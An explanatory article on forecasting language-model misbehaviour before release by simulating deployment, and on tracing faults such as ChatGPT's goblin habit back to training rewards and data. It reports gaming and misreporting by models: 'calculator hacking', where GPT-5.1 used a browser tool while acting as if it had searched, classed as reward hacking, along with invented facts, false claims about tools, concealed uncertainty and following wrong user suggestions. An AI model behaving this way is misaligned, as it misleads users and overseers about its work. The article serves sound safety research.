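Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 cover harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine include invented facts, false claims about tools and signs that a model is treating a conversation as a possible test.

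### How accurate the forecasts were

In the best-known result, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes (92%), where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted seven correctly (54%). All 13 cases involved harmful content, across three releases.

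Three of the six misses by the usual test, which uses difficult prompts, were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score. The test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine out of ten cases and the usual test in seven. The perfect scores are a weakness, since a test that every model passes can't predict an increase, but the gap between the methods depends heavily on this one category.

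A harder baseline to beat is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, and a statistical test over all 20 found no sign that it was better overall. Simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories with large changes but only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates had barely changed, which made the baseline very accurate, while the simulation had its own bias. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

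| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for false claims about tools was a clear success, predicting a threefold rise that the simple guess would have missed completely. The forecast for invented facts predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts for three releases. This may be accurate enough to spot a large change but not to confirm a small one.

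The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table are not strictly pre-release predictions. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

### Calculator hacking

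GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, so training had presumably rewarded the model for using the web tool whether or not it looked anything up. Few people would think to write a grader for this in advance, and users might not notice it because the answer can still be right.

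Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release on GPT-5 conversations, the automated audit found calculator hacking, so it would have revealed the behaviour before any user encountered it. This was a fairly easy test, since the team already knew about the behaviour, and OpenAI reports that it had the highest rate in GPT-5.1 of the misaligned behaviours the company forecast. The audit is largely untested on rarer behaviours.

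OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that deception in real traffic, measured more broadly to include reward hacking, invented facts and false claims about tools, fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking fell to 11 in 100,000 replies. The simulation then forecast a further fall to 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast.

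OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had included an early forecast for this behaviour, which it called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". OpenAI concluded from its forecasts as a whole that very significant increases in bad behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most worrying categories. Calculator hacking is not among those categories, and it remained rare. But it was getting worse, and a team that relied on the revised forecast of 1.7 would have stopped worrying about it.

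To find the cause, the researchers ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment. Write $r$ for the real rate, $r_{\text{old}}$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r_{\text{own}}$ for the rate when it answers its own. The error splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{old}}}$$

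The first factor compares the same model's real and simulated replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The second measures how much the conversations have changed since the old model. The second factor was at most about 2.5 in either direction in every category, so for calculator hacking, the unrealistic simulation must account for a factor of at least eight.

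Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software, because the simulation generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it has since fixed this mismatch. Browser misuse probably depends heavily on how the browser is set up, while a hateful reply needs no tools.

### Simulating the tools

Tools remain difficult because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tool's response.

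The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared real and simulated sessions side by side. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still detect differences.

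OpenAI has kept using the method. It made the same kind of estimate for GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.4 conversations, and the GPT-5.6 system card has separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for the company's internal use.

### Graders, rare events and missing users

A forecast can match the failure rate measured after release even if the grader is inaccurate, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose a model invents facts in 600 of every 100,000 replies and the grader recognises half of them. A perfect simulation would forecast 300, and the measurement after release would also be 300, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the 300 that the grader missed. As with any estimate that relies on a grader, experts have to label a random sample of replies to correct for the grader's errors.

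OpenAI had already validated its graders for its system cards, so they were tested on known faults. A grader for a newly discovered fault hasn't been validated this way, so someone who understands the fault should read both flagged and unflagged replies before the team finalizes the grader's instructions. Just before this step, experts also need to decide whether an odd pattern from the audit is a new fault, a harmless quirk or a known fault under another name.

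For some types of deception, the grader also depends on the model's chain of thought. For example, it can tell that a model invented a fact because the chain of thought shows it. If future models reveal less in their chains of thought, the measured rate of deception could fall even if the true rate stays the same.

Finding rare faults takes a large sample. The researchers looked for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found none. They assumed that the audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the result rules out new types that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A type occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and almost never fewer than ten.

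A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest a stratified sample that draws more heavily on conversations where trouble is likely. OpenAI has announced LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Both approaches need some idea of where trouble is likely, which is hard to get for an unknown fault.

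Privacy rules and technical limits also restrict what either method can find. OpenAI uses conversations only from people whose settings allow it. The simulation study removed identifying details and left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, all conversations with file attachments. The measured rates apply only to the remaining traffic. People may well choose a temporary chat for the questions that worry them most, and a fault in reading medical reports might appear mainly in conversations with attachments.

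### Audits with public chat data

Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's measurements because they can't access these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of 19 faults in the answers with the rates in real traffic.

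The public data worked surprisingly well for conversations two to three years old. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although the original conversations came from models without this fault. In the main simulation study, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also predicted which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use it to find common faults, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

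Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because the grader has to compare what the model told the user with its reasoning.

WildChat is least useful for studying tool use, which its short conversations rarely involve. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tool use, including calculator hacking. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behaviour, since these six categories make up most of that group. The public data is probably worse for tool use, but how much worse is unclear.

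Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging which replies were misaligned. For 11 of the models, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. They don't know whether this is because everyday chats reveal something about behaviour in serious situations or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but it is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias.

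Only the companies can check such estimates against real traffic, and so far this has been done only for OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. Sheahan and Carroll encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own private data, since developers could do so without releasing any conversations.

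## Tracing a failure to its training data and repairing it

A team that has found a failure in a deployed model also needs to find the labels or rewards that caused it, because the next model will probably learn from much of the same data. The search is easiest when the failure involves a word that a program can count. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often.

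### The goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem alarming at the time. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin", each of which is harmless in a single answer.

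Users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time, OpenAI divided the mentions of goblins by "personality", a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. The Nerdy personality, whose prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A trend picked up from the internet would have appeared more evenly across personalities, so the cause was probably specific to this one.

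The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but the increase from model to model suggested a fault in training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers without. If the reward were unrelated to these words, the figure should be around half. Comparing answers to the same task mattered because answers with these words might otherwise have received higher rewards just because the words appeared more often in easy tasks.

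Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although this reward applied only when the prompt was used. During training, the rates of goblin mentions with and without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3%, the share of other answers mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.03%. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from answers with the prompt to those without it. This is likely, but the company doesn't report a training run with only the Nerdy reward removed, so another reward for playful writing may have contributed.

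Developers often fine-tune a new model on an earlier model's answers, which gives a habit a second way to spread. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet its answers mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4's did.

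OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces, forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

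The investigation depended on people noticing something at four points. Users complained about the tone, a researcher thought of the two words, users and staff saw the second increase, and staff saw the goblins in GPT-5.5. Investigators used counts to measure the increase, trace it to one personality, identify the reward, and show that it had spread to other answers. A program could have compared how often two models used each word without the researcher's hint, but someone would still have had to pick "goblin" from a long list of mostly harmless changes.

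### How a reward spreads an unwanted habit

A reward can spread a habit without being designed to encourage it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait, $T$, then changes by the covariance of the two:

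$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose 10% of answers mention a goblin and a training step makes those answers 8% more likely on average. The covariance is $0.108 - 0.1 \times 1$, or 0.008, so the share rises to 10.8%. The formula gives the same result whether the grader rewarded the goblins themselves or the goblins appeared in answers that scored well for their humour. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by replacing the word "goblin" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again.

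Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which a user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The formula closely matched the measured change.

### Influence functions

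Data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. It is an alternative when counting words doesn't help, such as when a model calls melanomas under fingernails harmless or agrees to dangerous requests in many different ways. Measuring each example's contribution directly means removing it, retraining the model and seeing what changes, which would take a million training runs for a dataset of a million examples.

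An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $z$ is the training example, $z'$ is the output to explain, $L$ is the loss and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss rises when the weights move, and so how firmly the data as a whole hold them in place. In words, an example has a high influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely, and movement counts for more where the data hold the weights loosely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the output's loss if the team removed the example.

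A hypothetical model has two weights. One responds to dark patches, which are common in the data, and has a curvature of 10. The other responds to nails, which are rare, and has a curvature of 0.5. The output to explain is the answer "harmless" for a melanoma under a nail, and its gradient is (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Score without curvature | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mole on the back, labelled harmless | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
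| Melanoma under a nail, labelled harmless | (1, 2) | 4 | 4.2 |
| Melanoma under a nail, labelled cancer | (-1, -2) | -4 | -4.2 |

The influence of the wrongly labelled melanoma is $2 \times 1/10 + 1 \times 2/0.5$, or 4.2. Without the curvature, the mole on the back would rank first, even though removing it would barely change the first weight, because thousands of similar pictures would remain. The correctly labelled melanoma has a negative score because it counteracts the error.

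### Cost and reliability for large models

$H$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ numbers for a model with 70 billion weights. That is too many to store, so every practical method uses an approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied one to models with up to 52 billion weights. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. This took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 graphics processors and 334 to 1,335 GiB of storage, depending on the quality. Scoring all the examples for 1,000 outputs then took 4 to 14 minutes.

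A team that needs only a ranking of training examples can get one with much less computation. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) left out the curvature and used only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers and trained several models on the rest. An automated attack, which searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests, succeeded up to 22% less often. Many of the removed examples, such as failed tool calls and arithmetic stories, looked harmless, and a reader looking for dangerous content would have approved them.

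Scores for single examples are much less reliable. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. In a small test with GPT-2, the *LoRIF* scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of removing single examples, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that follows the whole training run instead of using only the final weights. For GPT-2, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation was 0.67 at a very low learning rate (the size of the training steps) but only 0.28 at a higher one.

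An example can also score high without containing what the team is looking for. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions found those sentences. With the best method for each grammatical pattern, 30% to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. Results for facts were worse. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. For one of the grammatical patterns, a keyword search got a perfect score and beat every influence method.

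The search tends to return examples with similar wording, partly because a single output contains more than the behaviour of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered the trait score in every test. A simplified version, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an ordinary influence function.

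Influence functions can also find biased preference labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), they beat all the other methods tested at finding labels that favoured long or flattering answers, though the researchers had created these errors by flipping labels. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution may give an incomplete picture. Attribution rankings are best used to decide which training examples an expert reads first.

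### Removing the suspects and retraining

A stronger test is to remove or correct the suspected examples, train the model again from the same starting point, and measure the failure in both versions. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, Ai2, publishes its training data. The 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 requests of this kind, 7.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with almost none before its last stage of training.

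That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. For each pair, the researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two answers. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference resembled the one between harmful and harmless answers to 150 test requests. At the top of the list, they found harmful requests for which GPT-4o, the grader, had scored an answer that complied above a refusal. A reader can recognise these systematic label errors without specialist knowledge.

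The researchers retrained the model after removing 30,000 pairs or swapping their labels. They compared their ranking with three others, including a random one.

| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers after removal | Harmful answers after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| By internal activity | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| By gradients | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| By a language model that rated toxicity | 3.6% | 3.7% |

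Random changes of the same size are an essential control, because they can also reduce failures. Xiao and Aranguri report that their method reduced harmful answers by 63% when the selected pairs were removed and by 78% when their labels were swapped. Swapping random labels also lowered the rate of harmful answers, from 7.6% to 5.0%. Compared with random changes, choosing the right pairs lowered the rate by a further 3.8 percentage points with removal and 3.3 with swapping. Swapping also reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal left it unchanged. Both methods made the model refuse safe requests somewhat more often.

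Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. When the researchers removed 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%.

The best result came from tracing the errors further back, to the language models that had written the answers. There were twenty, and some were heavily overrepresented among the suspect pairs. Removing every pair from four of these models cut harmful answers to 1.2% without reducing mathematics performance.

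The main drawback of such tests is the amount of computation needed for retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the attributions this way took about 5,700 hours of processor time. Restarting from a version saved just before the suspect stage, as Xiao and Aranguri did, avoids repeating most of the original training, but it can't remove a fault that the model learned before that point.

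### Choosing a repair

Teams often need several repairs together, because each one leaves part of the problem in place.

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | The wrong labels the team has found | Errors it missed, and the rule that caused them |
| Delete | The suspect examples | Indirect evidence for the same error, and a shortage of correct examples |
| Change the guideline or reward | Future labels and scores | Existing labels, models and saved outputs |
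| Retrain | The model's weights | Faults in the remaining data or in the starting model |
| Add an instruction at run time | Answers in products that use it | The weights, the training data and answers given without it |

Relabelling is usually best when experts know the right answer. If a team instead deletes every wrongly labelled example of melanoma under a fingernail, the next model has no such cancers to learn from and may still classify them as harmless. Deletion is safer when the right label is in doubt, but it may have less effect than the team expects. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, yet accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

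Changing the guideline or reward stops new errors from entering training, but the deployed model doesn't change until the team retrains it. The change can be small. Some of the repaired SWE-Gym tasks needed only one missing detail added to their instructions. Further training on good examples is cheaper than retraining from a version that predates the fault, but experiments on emergent misalignment show that it can hide bad behaviour from ordinary tests without removing it.

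An instruction at run time is the quickest repair but also the most superficial, because it doesn't change the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction banning creatures, for users who want the goblins back. The model can still produce goblins, so any developer who collects its answers without the instruction will get them in the data.

Reused answers can carry a habit into later models even after the team has removed its cause. As a rough model, let $x_k$ be the share of answers with the habit in generation $k$ and $m$ the share of the next model's fine-tuning examples that this generation wrote. Let $a$ be the factor by which the rest of training strengthens the habit. If the other examples are free of it, then

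$$x_{k+1} = a\,m\,x_k$$

Suppose the old model wrote half of the training examples. If a reward triples the habit, the share of answers that show it grows from 2% to 3% in one generation and to 4.5% in the next. If the team then removes the reward, $a$ falls to 1 and the share halves with each generation, to 2.3% and then 1.1%. If the team also filtered out nine in ten of the affected answers, the share would fall to about 0.2% in a single generation.

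Such a filter can only catch faults that are visible in the examples. Filtering for the word "goblin" would miss examples about pigeons, while filtering for every animal would also delete legitimate mentions of frogs. In subliminal learning, the examples show no visible sign of the fault, so the team may have to discard everything the faulty model wrote. To do that, it needs a record of each example's source.

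### Checking the repair on fresh examples

The old test set may contain the same error as the training data, so the team needs to test the repair on new examples that weren't used to find the fault. Xiao and Aranguri searched for the fault using requests written by a language model and tested on requests from real users.

For the fingernail error, the team could collect new photographs of dark patches under nails, along with a random sample of all patients. Biopsy results are the best labels, but doctors biopsy only patches that worry them, so the other patients need a later examination. Where the team has to rely on opinion, it should ask dermatologists who have not seen the old guideline, the old labels or either model's answers. It should ask them whether the patch is cancer, because asking them to classify it under the existing rules could bring back the old error. The dermatologists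 should settle their disagreements before anyone runs the models.

The team then runs the old and the repaired model on the same photographs and counts the cases where only one of them is right. If $b$ is the number that only the repaired model gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one does, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Values above about 2 are unlikely to be chance. Here is an invented result.

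| Fresh photographs | Number | Only the repaired model right | Only the old model right | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patches under nails | 200 | 70 | 4 | 7.7 |
| Random sample of patients | 1,000 | 22 | 18 | 0.6 |

The repair clearly worked on nails and showed no sign of harm elsewhere, though a sample of 1,000 could miss damage to a rare group. Retraining also changes some answers by chance, so a careful team would include a third model, retrained on the uncorrected data.

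For a language model, the team should run the check with the run-time instruction switched off, so that it tests the model rather than the instruction. The check should also include prompts that resemble the faulty data. Counting known words is not enough, because searching for "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons. Readers who know nothing about the case could compare answers from both models, without being told which is which, and note any odd habits. The team should also run the check on the next model, since GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even though it never had a Nerdy personality.
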